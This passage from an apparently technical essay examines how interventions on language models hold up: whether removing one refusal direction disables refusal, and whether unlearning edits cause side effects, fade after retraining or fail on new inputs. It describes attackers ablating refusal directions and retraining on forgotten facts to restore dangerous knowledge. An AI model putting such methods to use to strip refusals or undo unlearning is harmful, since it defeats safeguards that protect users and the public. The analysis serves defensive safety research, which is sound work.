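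### More than one direction for refusal

With refusal, the attacker rather than the developer is trying to remove a behaviour. An attacker who wants a chat model to comply with harmful requests has to disable refusal, so several independent mechanisms for it would make the model safer. If two directions in the activations were each enough to produce refusal, the model would still refuse after an attacker removed only one.

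Two vectors can produce the same behaviour without the model having two separate routes to it. Suppose adding either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests. Both might feed into one later mechanism, or one might act through a dormant pathway. A better test is to remove each direction separately, and then both together, on harmful requests that the model normally refuses. If removing the first direction alone stops the refusals, the second was not enough to produce them on those requests. If refusals stop only when both are removed, either the model was using both routes or one was a backup for the other.

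The angle between the directions isn't enough to determine this. If they are 60 degrees apart, removing the first from a signal that lies along the second leaves 75% of the signal in the second direction. If they are at right angles, the whole signal remains at that layer. But a later layer may compute the second signal from the first, in which case removing the first would weaken both, so researchers would have to measure the signal along the second direction in later layers after removing the first.

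### The same result on the test, different results elsewhere

An intervention can pass its main test and still have side effects, wear off after further training or fail on new kinds of input. The five-component network shows how these can come apart. Suppose the behaviour is giving out a dangerous fact, and component 2 also helps with an unrelated, useful task. A developer tries four interventions, and each stops the model from answering the usual question:

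| Intervention | Useful task | Question in a new format | After one change is undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 2 and 3 | Harmed | No answer | Behaviour returns |
| Remove 1, 3 and 5 | Unharmed | No answer | Behaviour returns |
| Remove all five | Harmed | No answer | No answer |
| Block the answer in its usual format | Unharmed | **Answers** | Behaviour returns |

The last column follows from how the sets work. If an intervention removes only the components it has to, restoring any one of them makes some set complete again. An intervention has to remove at least two components from every set to keep working after any single one is restored. Here that means removing all five, which also does the most damage. A developer who looks for the smallest effective change will therefore tend to find one that restoring a single component can undo.

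Side effects depend partly on how a model organises its knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) keeps the data and unlearning algorithms the same and varies only the model. With all three algorithms, models whose representations overlapped less could forget the target with less damage to the knowledge they were meant to keep. In Boglioni and colleagues' tests, SimNPO slightly reduced general ability. AlphaEdit, one of the methods that locate knowledge first, could not separate similar facts, and stronger settings damaged the facts to be kept almost as much as those to be forgotten.

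A general benchmark can miss this kind of harm if none of its tasks use the affected component. Tests should include tasks that use some of the same components as the target, and facts that closely resemble it. Guo and colleagues tested general knowledge and neighbouring facts, and found slightly fewer unintended changes to neighbouring facts when they edited the lookup layers.

The **persistence** of an intervention's effect is hard to predict from the original mechanism, because further training can change which parts matter. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that as a model trained further on IOI, other parts compensated more and more for the loss of one attention head. An ablation that worked before such training might work less well afterwards. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that gradient-based methods were better than others at identifying components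 that would still be important after the model's weights changed, which suggests that developers can partly anticipate the problem.

The direct test is to train the edited model further and check whether the behaviour returns. Boglioni and colleagues trained on similar information about other people, which could happen in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues retrained on half of the forgotten facts, which is closer to a deliberate attack. An intervention might survive one of these kinds of training but not the other.

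Steering vectors that had identical effects in testing can have different effects on **new inputs**. Suppose that on the tested prompts, a vector's effect on the target behaviour equals its first coordinate. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) then both have an effect of 1. If a later layer adds the second coordinate to the first on another kind of prompt, the effects there are 1 and 6. Prompts in another language or format might reveal such a difference, as multiple-choice questions did for the edited sports facts.

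Developers can also look for the cause of such failures before they happen. Gong and colleagues' search starts from a model that has already lost a pathway, as a model has after an intervention. Repeating the search on the edited model would show which components now support the behaviour, if the behaviour still appears on some inputs. If it never appears, the search can't be used, because there is nothing to measure, and developers have to rely on new prompts and further training to bring the behaviour back.
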